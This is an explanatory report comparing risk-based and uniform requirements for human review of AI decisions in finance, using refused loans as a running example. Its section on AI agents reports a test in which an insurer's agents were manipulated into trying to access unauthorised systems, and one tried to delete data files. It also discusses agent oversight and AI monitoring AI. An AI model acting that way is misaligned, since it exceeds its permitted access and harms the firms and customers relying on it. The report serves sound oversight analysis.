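# Risk-based and uniform requirements for human review of AI decisions in financial regulation

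## How automated credit decisions work and how people can oversee them

Banks, insurers and other financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, which insurance claims to pay and which payments to block. Human review means that a person checks such a decision and has the power to change it. Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee financial firms, disagree about when a firm must provide it. Under a uniform requirement, a firm must involve a person in the same way in every decision of a broad class, such as all refusals of credit. Under a risk-based requirement, the form and amount of human oversight depend on the assessed risk of each use case (a specific application of AI in the firm). Refused loans are a good test of both approaches because lenders have automated credit decisions for decades, and a refusal can matter a great deal to the applicant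 but hardly at all to the bank.

AI is now common in finance. The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, survey the UK industry every two years, most recently in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), although the regulators warn that changes in the survey's sample and scope limit the comparison. Among the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out tasks. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes. The figures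 for agents are a poor guide to automation in lending, because much older scoring systems can refuse an applicant without an agent. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) measured automated decisions more directly. It found that 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*.

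### From application to decision

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, reconstructed how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about a million euros. They held a round table with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people, ten from lenders and the rest from organisations such as the German financial supervisor, debt counselling services and Schufa, the country's main credit bureau. Because the study relies on what insiders said and did not sample loan files, it is good evidence of the routes an application can take but cannot show how many applications take each one.

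The applicant fills in a form online or with an adviser at a branch. The bank combines the answers with its own records of the person's income, spending and account history. It also obtains a score from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on how people handle their debts. The score reflects missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The bank's system uses these data to compute a rating of creditworthiness, which many lenders express as a probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. The systems in the German study used fairly simple rules set by managers. Other banks use machine learning, in which a model derives its own rules from past loans. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, mentions decision trees and neural networks in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible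 Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Some lenders build such models and others buy them.

To turn scores into decisions, a bank's managers choose a cutoff, the worst score at which the bank will still lend. They also write policy rules that apply regardless of the score. For example, a bank may refuse anyone who is currently bankrupt or whose repayments would exceed a set share of income.

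The German banks show staff the result as a traffic light. Front-office staff should generally approve the loan on green and reject it on red. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the loan officer refers the application to a risk analyst (elsewhere often called an underwriter), who considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the system. Staff can also depart from a green or red light, or bypass the system and process the application by hand. Lenders call it an override when a person replaces the model's outcome with a different one.

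One adviser told Züger and colleagues about a couple who needed this latitude. The man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. The money would easily last until his pension began in ten months, but the rating system treated him as having no income and would always refuse the couple unless a person overruled it. Another interviewee blamed the application forms, which have fixed fields and no space for free text. Such forms can leave out relevant facts before any model runs, so a reviewer who looked only at the same fields would probably refuse the couple too. Discretion can also work against the customer. An adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turn down a sound business because the bank once suffered a default in the same sector.

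### Two kinds of error

An adverse credit decision is a refusal of credit, a cut to existing credit, or an offer on worse terms than those requested. Someone who asks for €10,000 and gets €6,000 has received one, and so has a cardholder whose limit the bank lowers even though they hadn't applied for anything.

A lender can err by refusing someone who would have repaid, or by lending to someone who defaults. A stricter cutoff makes the first error more common and the second rarer. Suppose a loan earns the lender €600 if the borrower repays and costs it €5,400 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit is 600(1 − *p*) − 5,400*p*, which is positive only while *p* is below 10%. The lender therefore refuses applicants with a *p* of 15%. Of a hundred such applicants, 85 would repay, but the €51,000 earned from them would not cover the €81,000 lost on the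 other 15, so refusing them all is the right decision for the lender's profits.

A reviewer who merely approves more people with the same score has in effect moved the cutoff, which will prevent some mistaken refusals but lead to more bad loans. To reduce both errors, the reviewer must either predict repayment from the same data more accurately than the model does or know something missing from the data, such as when the applicant's pension starts.

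A lender can see which of its loans went bad but can rarely tell which of its refusals were mistakes, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. It can search credit bureau records for refused applicants who then borrowed elsewhere, but that covers only people whom a competitor accepted, perhaps on different terms. It can also lend to a random sample of people below the cutoff and see who repays. In the example above, this would cost an average of €300 per loan at a *p* of 15%, which may explain why a lender would hesitate. The missing data also affect later models, since a bank that builds its next model from its own loans has no repayment history for the people it refused.

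### When a person can step in

"Human oversight" can refer to several different arrangements. The FSB's draft lists six common ones, which differ most in when a person acts. The example of the retiring couple can illustrate the differences.

Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves each decision before it takes effect. An employee would review the couple's refusal and could ask about the missing income before the bank sent any letter. The FSB considers this form suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in the approval of a health insurance claim. Others use the term differently. Computer scientists mostly apply it to people who help to train a model, according to Züger and colleagues, who would extend it to everyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage of a system's life. The European Commission defined it as human intervention in every decision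 cycle, which it regarded as "neither possible nor desirable". Disputes about regulation concern the narrow sense, in which a person approves every decision.

Most of the other forms of oversight operate across many decisions. Under human-on-the-loop oversight, a person monitors the system and steps in only at intervals or when something is flagged. Referral on a yellow light works this way. The analyst sees the flagged applications before the bank decides on them, and the rest go through on the system's recommendation. This might well fail the couple, because a rating system would not treat an applicant with no income as borderline. It would show a red light, and nobody would refer the file to an analyst.

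AI-assisted monitoring, which the FSB calls "AI-in-the-loop", adds software that tracks the decisions and alerts staff to anything unusual. An alert might show that refusals of applicants over sixty had doubled in a month. That could lead staff to a faulty rule behind many refusals like the couple's, but it would be unlikely to lead them to an isolated case. The FSB expects firms to have more reason to use such tools as they use AI for more purposes.

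With human-in-command oversight, people set the system's limits and degree of autonomy but do not review individual decisions. For example, managers could bar the system from automatically refusing applicants who have large savings but no salary. A person would then consider the couple's application, but only if managers had anticipated cases like theirs.

Shutdown mechanisms, or "kill switches", let staff halt the system or restrict what it does. The FSB counts a gradual handover from automatic to human operation as one of these mechanisms. A lender that discovered an error in its income data could stop automatic refusals and send every application to an underwriter until it fixed the error. This would not help applicants it had already refused unless it also re-examined their files.

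The last form of oversight to take place is contestability, an affected person's ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. The FSB's example is a customer who appeals a loan denial because they suspect bias. At this stage, the couple could explain the severance payment and produce the pension letter. This is an advantage over approval in advance, where the employee often has only the file that the model had. But contestability helps only applicants who know they can object and take the trouble to do so, whereas human-in-the-loop review covers every applicant. A lender can combine the two.

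In any of these forms of oversight, the person may simply accept the machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. Lending seems to encourage it, because an employee who wrongly overrides a recommendation to reject may have to answer for a default, but if the employee wrongly upholds it, nobody can observe that the applicant would have repaid. Measuring how strong the bias is among actual reviewers requires experiments and lenders' records. The Financial Stability Board treats oversight as meaningful only if reviewers have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Its draft suggests that firms reward staff for the quality of their reviews and study the pattern of overrides. For AI agents, it also recommends that firms investigate reviewers who approve every recommendation unchanged.

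### Who chooses the form

The law can require one form of human oversight for a whole class of credit decisions, or it can let each firm choose the form according to risk. A uniform requirement gives applicants the same protection at every bank, but it also obliges banks to spend staff time on every refusal in the class, including the many that no reviewer would change. If firms choose, they can assign underwriters to the cases where review is most likely to change the outcome, but applicants' protection then depends on how each firm rates the risk. A firm that considers only the risk to itself may overlook serious harm to applicants, because a refused loan that poses no danger to a bank's solvency may decide whether a household gets through the year.

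Some officials doubt that human approval of each decision deserves so much emphasis. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Such accountability is compatible with either risk-based or uniform review requirements, since a firm can be accountable for a system even if nobody reviews its individual decisions.

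A technology-neutral rule applies the same duties whether a person, a simple scorecard or an AI model makes the decision. The FSB's draft commends "risk-based" and "technology-neutral" approaches in the same sentence, and the two are often confused, but "risk-based" describes how a rule sets the amount of oversight. A rule can have either property without the other, as these four invented rules show.

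| | Same duty throughout the class | Duty depends on assessed risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-neutral** | Every refused applicant may ask a person to reconsider, however the bank reached its decision | The bank tests every credit model, from spreadsheet to neural network, as strictly as the possible harm warrants |
| **Specific to AI** | A person must approve every refusal that an AI system recommends | The bank rates each AI use case and requires human approval only where the rating is high |

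In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, issued principles for managing the risks of models in banks. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the principles as technology-neutral, although the PRA deliberately included factors relevant to AI.

The choice affects applicants. In the German study, staff who worked with the recommendation system called it AI, while managers insisted it was a set of rules with no machine learning. Under a rule specific to AI, the couple's protection could depend on who was right. A neutral rule would cover them in either case, but because it is written for every kind of decision, it may do little to address problems specific to some AI models, such as outputs that even the bank's own specialists cannot fully explain.

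### Law, guidance and good practice

Rules on human review also differ in their legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding law, which courts or public authorities can enforce, and they may give the applicant a right against the lender. Supervisory guidance sets out how a supervisor expects firms to behave. A firm that departs from guidance has not necessarily broken the law, but it can expect its supervisor to ask why, and the supervisor may be able to act under the underlying binding rules. A consultation draft has even less force because it sets out only what an authority is considering.

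International good practice has no legal force of its own. The FSB published its final recommendations on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), they comprise 12 voluntary practices, including human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each AI application, and the FSB stresses that they are not binding international standards. National supervisors may still draw on them when writing their own guidance. The June draft had already made clear that firms following the practices must still meet their domestic legal obligations. A binding law can entitle the retiring couple to have a person review their application, whereas under guidance alone they would depend on the bank's own procedures and how closely its supervisor was watching.

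## Singapore and the Financial Stability Board: oversight scaled to each use

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. MAS expects each firm to rate the risk of its own uses of AI and to control the riskier ones more tightly, a clear example of a risk-based model. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and firms may tailor their approach to their risk profiles, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

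The guidelines are not law. A firm that disregards them commits no offence and incurs no civil penalty, although MAS may count this against the firm when assessing how risky it is. A refused applicant cannot enforce the guidelines in court. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* refers to "requirements" that "enter into force", which makes the guidelines sound more binding than they are.

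As of December 2026, firms do not yet have to meet any of the expectations. Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, reported that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Sections 3 and 4 cover the board's oversight of AI risks and the systems for managing them. Sections 5 and 6 cover life cycle controls on AI systems, from design to retirement, and the staff and resources a firm needs. MAS's November 2025 draft placed human oversight among the life cycle controls, along with others such as data management, fairness and testing. If MAS has kept that arrangement, a bank should be able to rate its lending model from October 2027 but has another year to put the matching human oversight in place.

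MAS added the second year after proposing a single twelve-month transition period in the draft. The overall structure seems unchanged. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* lists four areas in the draft (oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and capability and capacity), and MAS is now phasing in the same four. According to Tan, MAS said that respondents expressed "strong support" for a principles-based and risk-proportionate approach. MAS has put off the question of AI agents and will consult firms in 2027 about what further guidance would be useful.

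The guidelines also cover banks that buy their scoring models from other companies, which is common in lending. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if a third party developed or operates it. A bank therefore could not blame the vendor if an applicant complained about being refused a loan.

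The 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) that MAS issued in 2018 are older but more specific about appeals. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes them as principles for responsible AI use in financial services. Under two of them, firms should let people appeal AI-driven decisions that affect them, and should consider verified additional information when reviewing those decisions. The FEAT principles are also voluntary, but a firm that followed them would let the retiring couple whose severance payment the rating system ignored submit the pension letter.

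### How a firm rates a use case

MAS set out its rating method in the November 2025 draft, and the wording may change in the final guidelines. According to Fintech News Singapore, the draft drew on MAS's 2024 review of major banks' use of AI.

A firm first identifies where it uses AI, including in software it has bought, and records each use in an inventory. A system missing from the inventory will get no rating and may get no controls.

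The firm then assesses each use case on three dimensions. Impact is the harm the use could do to the firm, its customers or others. Complexity covers how complicated the AI is and how new it is to that kind of task. Reliance is how much the firm depends on the AI's output, which is greater if the system acts by itself than if a person checks the output before it takes effect.

The firm combines its assessments of the three dimensions into an overall rating of risk materiality, meaning how much harm the use case could do. MAS lets the firm decide how to combine them. The firm then chooses controls proportionate to the rating. It should repeat this process if the use changes, for example if a bank that has used a model only to advise its loan officers starts letting it reject applicants automatically.

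The example below applies the method to three uses of AI. Its scores, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the formulas for combining them are invented.

- **An internal document summariser.** A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, condenses long policy papers for employees who can open the originals. A bad summary would probably waste some time, so impact is 1. The model is very complex, which gives it a 3, but reliance is only 1.
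- **A fraud alert.** A machine learning model flags suspicious card payments, and an analyst decides whether to block each one. Mistakes can cost customers money or leave them stranded at a checkout, so impact is 2, and complexity is also 2. Reliance is harder to score. The analyst's decision on every alert argues for a 1, but nobody looks at the payments that the model lets through, so 2 seems fairer.
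- **A retail loan refusal.** A simple scorecard automatically refuses applicants below the cutoff. Impact is 3 because the applicant may badly need the money. Complexity is 1, and reliance is 3 because no person sees the application.

The table shows each use case's rating under three possible formulas. The first averages the three scores and rates a result below 1.5 as low and one of 2.5 or above as high. The second uses the highest of the three scores. The third uses only the impact score, and the firm considers complexity and reliance later, when it chooses controls.

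| Use case | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Average | Highest score | Impact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | 1 | 3 | 1 | Medium (1.67) | High | Low |
| Fraud alert | 2 | 2 | 2 | Medium (2.00) | Medium | Medium |
| Retail loan refusal | 3 | 1 | 3 | Medium (2.33) | High | High |

Averaging gives all three uses the same rating, because the scorecard's simplicity offsets the serious harm that a refusal can do. Taking the highest score gives the summariser the same rating as the refused loan, so the bank would devote much of its effort to a tool that can do little damage. Using impact alone gives the most intuitive order here, but it would miss the risk of an opaque model failing in unforeseen ways. A bank could defend any of these formulas, and its choice could affect a refused applicant as much as the scores do.

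The rating also depends on whose harm the bank counts. If the bank counted only its own losses, it might give the refusal an impact of 1. A rating based on impact alone would then be as low for the refusal as for the summariser. MAS guarded against this by including customers in the draft's definition of impact.

Reliance poses a further difficulty because human review lowers its score. Suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network, so that the refusal scores 3 on every dimension and is rated high. The bank then has an underwriter approve every refusal. Reliance falls to 1, the average falls to 2.33 and the rating becomes medium. A manager might argue that a medium-rated system does not need an underwriter on every file. But without the underwriter, reliance would return to 3 and the rating to high.

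In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board breaks this circle by expecting firms to assess both inherent risk, the risk before any controls, and residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. If the bank uses inherent risk to decide whether it needs the underwriter, it cannot use the underwriter's presence as a reason to remove the underwriter. The bank can then use residual risk to judge whether the review is enough. It should lower its estimate of residual risk only if the underwriter catches errors, since an underwriter who accepts every recommendation leaves the bank as reliant on the model as before.

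### From the rating to a person

A sensible bank would probably tell staff to consult the original before acting on a summary from the summariser, and would check a few summaries from time to time. The fraud model needs more oversight. Besides having analysts handle the alerts, the bank should investigate a sample of the payments that raised no alert, because it relies entirely on the model for these.

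A high rating for the loan model would justify testing by people who did not build it, regular comparison of refusal rates between groups of applicants, and strong human oversight, but banks could still choose different forms of oversight. One bank might have an underwriter approve every refusal, another might refer only the applications near the cutoff, and a third might rely on appeals. All three could call their arrangements proportionate, but only the first would guarantee that a person looked at the retiring couple's file.

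The main difference from a uniform requirement is that MAS expects a firm to justify its controls and does not itself require a human reviewer for refused borrowers.

Singapore's firms have some shared advice on these choices. MAS set up Project MindForge in 2023 so that financial institutions, industry associations, technology companies and consultants could study AI risks together. MAS announced the consortium's toolkit on 20 March 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). The toolkit includes a detailed handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, and covers older forms of AI, generative AI and AI agents.

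Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore’s MAS Rolls Out AI Risk Toolkit* describes the handbook's four parts: scope and oversight, AI risk management, lifecycle management, and enablers such as skills and infrastructure. These mirror the areas of MAS's draft guidelines. "Oversight" in the first part's title refers mainly to directors and senior managers supervising the firm's use of AI as a whole, not to an underwriter reviewing a refusal. A bank could have an excellent board committee on AI with nobody who reconsiders declined loans.

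A supplement to the handbook collects case studies from financial institutions, including the difficulties they had with implementation. The case studies could help a small lender that has never rated a model. But the handbook is advice by the industry for the industry, and the consortium published it more than six months before MAS finalised the guidelines. MAS has said the handbook will be updated periodically.

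### Sound Practice 10

The FSB's approach is similar to Singapore's, partly because some of the same people were involved. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, described the Singapore draft as "proportionate, risk-based guidelines", according to Fintech News Singapore. Ho also leads the FSB's working group on AI, according to the address on a July 2026 letter from the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026). The agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence for the approach than if they had reached it independently.

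Under Sound Practice 10 in the FSB's June draft, human oversight should be appropriate and effective, and should reflect the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of the use case.

The FSB uses "materiality" to mean the importance of a use case to the firm's viability, its critical operations and its ability to meet key legal obligations, including those towards customers. A credit model is highly material to a bank that depends on consumer loans and less so to one for which they are a minor business. Risk refers to the features of a use case that could harm the firm or its customers.

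MAS combines materiality and risk in a single rating, whereas the FSB distinguishes them, even if a firm assesses both in one process. Its example is an AI agent that performs a minor task but has access to sensitive data or important computer systems. An agent that collects payslips from loan applicants would fit this description, because the bank could manage without it but the agent could still leak the applicants' salaries. The distinction can also protect applicants, since a small lending business may be immaterial to a large bank and still carry a high risk of harm to the people it refuses.

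Autonomy, the third factor, is how much the system does without a person, so it overlaps with what MAS calls reliance. Complexity and explainability affect how well a reviewer can check a decision. An underwriter can go through a scorecard line by line and notice that it gave no points for a large savings balance. If a neural network gives a score without reasons, the underwriter can still look for mistakes in the application but cannot easily tell whether the model itself made one.

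Opaque models thus need more oversight but are harder to oversee. The FSB partly recognises this problem by listing the feasibility of human oversight among the factors a firm should consider when assessing risk. If people cannot usefully check a system, the bank should treat it as riskier and perhaps choose a simpler model, rather than give up on reviewing it.

The FSB gives no formula for choosing a form of oversight based on the five factors. It lets firms consider technical feasibility, proportionality and "resource effectiveness". A firm may therefore choose a lighter form to reduce costs, if the law allows it.

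### When oversight is meaningful

Where a firm does involve people, the FSB wants their involvement to improve decisions, prevent harm or provide redress. It considers ability, authority and incentive necessary for this, and an underwriter who must approve a bank's refusals could lack any of the three. An underwriter who sees only the applicant's score lacks the ability to find errors in it. One who can confirm a refusal alone but needs two signatures to reverse it has limited authority to correct the model. A bonus for the number of files closed per day gives the underwriter an incentive to agree with the model.

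The FSB also suggests that a system could be designed to prompt for human feedback in certain situations or to attach a confidence score to each output, so that reviewers know where to concentrate. Either feature would help with borderline cases, but not with clear refusals like the retiring couple's.

The FSB also recommends that firms have people who did not design or develop a deployed system monitor it, and that they document who is responsible at each stage. Firms should assess whether reviewers are effective, and use what they learn from overrides to improve both the system and the review process. For instance, if underwriters keep approving recently retired applicants whom the model rejected, the bank could add a field for the pension's start date, which would also help later applicants whose files no person reviews.

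A low number of overrides is harder to interpret. Suppose underwriters review 1,000 refusals and reverse two. If only two of the files contained an error, the underwriters caught everything. If 40 did, they missed at least 38. The override rate is 0.2% either way, so the bank can tell which happened only by having someone else re-examine a sample of the files. The FSB's advice to investigate rubber-stamping by people who review AI agents is therefore sound, but a high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. The FSB also wants firms to investigate overrides that suggest an agent is badly misaligned with the firm's goals.

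The FSB advises firms to define triggers for changing the form of oversight, at least for generative AI and agents. It also treats more intensive human oversight as a temporary remedy for a poorly performing model. But a lender would need enough trained underwriters to switch from automatic refusals to human review, and one that had automated nearly everything might no longer employ them. DIGIT reports that the FSB's final report identifies the loss of staff skills as a risk.

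The FSB's example of contestability, an appeal against a loan denial over suspected bias, is somewhat narrow. An applicant with a single refusal letter has little evidence of bias, which usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. The couple with the severance payment would instead complain that the bank had overlooked their money. The FSB's discussion of human oversight also does not advise telling applicants that they may appeal, so a bank could set up an appeals desk that few people knew about and still claim to have followed the example.

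In the final version of October 2026, the FSB added considerations on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, according to DIGIT. Human oversight is still the tenth practice. DIGIT's journalist describes it in one line without mentioning materiality or explainability, but that does not show that the FSB dropped those two factors.

### AI that oversees AI

AI agents make it harder to match oversight to risk. According to the FSB's draft, as quoted in The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), they "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight" because they might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. A conventional credit model only produces a score, but an agent handling a loan application might request documents, query several databases and write to the applicant, and any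 of these steps could go wrong before a person sees the result.

DIGIT describes a case from the final report in which a large life insurer tested AI agents and found that they could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The case supports the FSB's advice to test agents thoroughly and limit their access. It doesn't show how often such failures happen in everyday use, or whether a human reviewer would have caught them.

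The FSB recommends that firms require human approval at selected points in an AI agent's work. A firm might forbid certain actions, require approval for risky ones, and demand one or two human authorisations for transactions above a set value. This is a compromise between approving every action and only monitoring the agent. In lending, a bank could let an agent gather documents and calculate a debt ratio on its own but require an underwriter to approve any refusal. The underwriter's check would be of limited use if the agent had misread a payslip, which is presumably why the FSB also wants firms to record the agent's reasoning at each decision point and the tools it used.

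People cannot read all of those records. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* argues that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations. The FSB accepts that in some cases machines may have to do most of the monitoring, though it says firms and individuals remain accountable. A May 2026 toolkit from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, also addresses AI that oversees AI.

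Automated monitoring is better at finding widespread faults than isolated mistakes, and a monitor that uses the same data as the lending model will have the same gaps. The bank must also rate the monitor's risk, because the monitor is itself a use of AI and the bank may rely on it heavily.

### Who checks the firm's own rating?

The most serious objection to the risk-based model is that the firm that pays for the controls also decides how strong they need to be. A bank that rates its loan refusals as medium risk instead of high may save the cost of several underwriters. It could reach the lower rating without lying by averaging its scores, as the illustration showed. It could also divide its lending into many small use cases, such as store cards, overdrafts and car loans, and find that each has only a modest impact.

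Firms have good reasons to want this freedom, and not all of them are self-serving. Employees know what their systems do and when they change, while a supervisor could not rate every AI tool in every bank. A document summariser also needs less strict review than a credit model. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported on a July speech by Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who also chairs the committee responsible for the FSB report. The headline was that low-risk AI should get lighter regulation. But lighter regulation depends on correctly judging which AI is low-risk, and under this model the firm makes that judgment.

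Industry responses to the consultations were favourable. ASIFMA (2026), the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI adoption while protecting consumers and markets. GFMA welcomed the FSB's draft and its leadership on the subject. The FSB (2026) lists respondents including the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks, as well as organisations outside banking such as the AI Standards Lab. Support from trade associations suggests that their members find the approach acceptable, but it is poor evidence that the approach protects rejected loan applicants, who seldom have an association to respond on their behalf.

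There are three places where someone might correct a rating that is too low. The first is inside the firm, where a risk department or auditor can challenge the team that wants to use the model. MAS also expects the board and senior management to provide effective oversight and make clear who is accountable. These checks should deter carelessness, but everyone involved works for the same bank and may underestimate the same harm to outsiders.

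The supervisor can provide a more independent check. If it obtained the inventories of ten banks and found that nine rated automatic refusals as high risk, it could ask the tenth to explain its lower rating. MAS has already compared several banks' practices, in its 2024 review. The comparison would miss the problem if all ten banks used the same lenient formula. Shared advice such as the MindForge handbook makes ratings easier to compare but may lead many firms to make the same mistake.

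Applicants are the people most likely to notice that a particular decision is wrong, but they do not normally see the bank's risk rating of its scoring model. Although they can complain about a refusal, they can hardly argue that the bank gave too little weight to impact when it rated the model. Their complaints could still be useful to a supervisor, who would have reason to question a low-risk rating if the bank reversed half of its refusals on appeal.

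Even an honest rating does not prove that the resulting controls work. Andrew J Devin, an independent respondent with a background in financial services and technology, accepted that the FSB had covered the main risks of AI, but asked whether the final practices should specify what evidence a firm needs so that others can verify, reconstruct and defend an AI-assisted decision. Another respondent to the consultation supported a menu of proportionate practices but also wanted them to be easier to test.

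For example, a bank that uses AI to score loan applications might produce a policy requiring underwriters to review all refusals, along with certificates from their training. Neither document would show what an underwriter did with a particular application. To show that, the bank would need to have kept the data and model version behind the score, the information the underwriter saw, and the underwriter's decision and reasons. A supervisor could then pick refusals at random and check whether anyone had really considered them.

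The FSB's advice to track overrides is incomplete, because automation bias would be hidden in the decisions where an underwriter agrees with the model, and those produce no override. Keeping a full record of each agreement would take time and money, and reviewers might learn to paste in the same sentence whenever they confirmed a refusal. A bank could limit the work and expense by keeping full records only for a random sample of files, as long as the underwriters did not know in advance which files were in it.

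The additions on documentation in the FSB's final report may partly address Devin's concern. But the practices remain voluntary, so a firm that cannot produce such evidence has not breached them. In Singapore, MAS will be able to ask for that evidence as a supervisor. However, if human oversight is still among the life cycle controls, firms have until October 2028 to meet that part of the guidelines.

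## Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates: human review required for named uses

A supervisor that doubts firms' ratings of their own AI can name the uses in which a person must review the output or make the decision, and let firms choose the controls for everything else. Authorities in Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have taken versions of this approach through guidance, while the European Union has put a list of high-risk uses into a statute. Hong Kong's securities regulator names particular activities. The city's banking supervisor defines the uses by the technology and how recently the bank deployed it, and the UAE's central bank defines them by how the decision affects the customer.

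### Investment advice in Hong Kong

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses Hong Kong's brokers and fund managers, issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024. The circular took effect immediately, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), and guides firms on meeting their existing regulatory obligations when they use these models. Firms were already using them to answer clients' questions, write research reports and inform investment decisions.

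Most of the SFC's circular resembles Singapore's approach. Firms should scale their controls to the impact and risk of each use, as Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI language models* explains. But the SFC itself classes some uses as high-risk, including investment recommendations, advice and research for investors or clients. For these uses, a person must review all of the model's output before anyone acts on it, according to Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI*. The SFC expects this review because of the activity, not because deployment is at an early stage.

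The reviewer's task is fairly narrow. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* describes it as a review for factual accuracy. If a model recommends a bond fund to a retired client and gives the annual fee as 0.2% when it is 2%, the reviewer should catch the error. But if the figures are correct and the fund would lock up money the client needs next month, a check of the facts alone would let the recommendation through, and the client would have to rely on the firm's other duties.

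The SFC also acknowledged that a blanket requirement for a human in the loop may be impractical for some activities. Its example is communication surveillance, in which software scans employees' messages for signs of misconduct. A firm would have little reason to use the software if someone still had to read every message it cleared.

The SFC's list does not include bank loans, which fall under the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's central banking institution and bank supervisor.

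### Generative AI in Hong Kong's banks

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) set out its expectations on 19 August 2024 in a circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. It covers customer-facing uses of generative AI, such as chatbots, targeted marketing and automated investment advisers. The HKMA was concerned that generative AI models are hard to explain and can "hallucinate", producing statements that sound realistic but are false or incomplete.

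The HKMA says banks that deploy customer-facing generative AI should validate the models properly and, in particular, keep a human in the loop "during the early stage" of deployment. This means that people keep control of the decision-making process to ensure that the outputs are accurate and not misleading. The HKMA also suggests human-in-the-loop review as one way to remove bias.

The circular does not define the early stage. A bank could count from the launch of each application or from the launch of its first one. It could also look to the whole industry, since the HKMA described banks' adoption of generative AI as at an early stage in 2024. A bank that launched a chatbot that autumn could argue in December 2026 that it no longer needs a person to check the answers, and the circular would not clearly rule this out. A test based on performance would be easier to enforce. For example, it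 might let a bank end routine review only after checkers had found fewer than one serious error in 1,000 answers for six months.

Customers should also be able to opt out of generative AI during the early stage and ask for human intervention in its decisions, "as far as practicable". If a bank cannot offer an opt-out, it should let customers request a review of the decision. The circular is unclear on whether this review option also ends with the early stage. Beyond these additions, the HKMA expects banks to take a risk-based approach and to apply its 2019 principles on big data analytics and AI to generative AI. Those principles cover governance, fairness, transparency and data privacy.

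A conventional scorecard generates no new content, so the 2024 circular would not cover the retiring couple's refusal. The 2019 principles might, if the system counted as big data analytics or AI. If a large language model had refused the same application, the couple would have had a stronger claim to human review, even though a scorecard can overlook a severance payment just as easily. That claim would depend on the bank's use counting as customer-facing and still being in its early stage.

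### Later changes in Hong Kong

On 26 March 2026, the HKMA sent banks a further set of consumer protection principles, *Consumer Protection in the Use of Alternative Data* (2026), which apply to credit risk assessment among other operations. Alternative data generally means information from outside the usual credit records, such as whether someone pays their phone bill on time.

In October the HKMA announced a broader AI framework for banks, focused on accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the framework replaces or relaxes the HKMA's 2024 expectations. The HKMA's online register has listed the annex to the 2024 circular as current, but that entry may predate the framework. A cautious bank would keep following the circular until the HKMA withdrew it.

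The HKMA has also published a discussion paper on the governance of AI agents in banking. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reported on 25 November that the industry had welcomed the authority's latest paper, although smaller banks could find model governance difficult. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, responded to the discussion paper in Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, which proposes a practical test of whether customers can contest an agent's decision and applies it to two versions of a hypothetical loan application.

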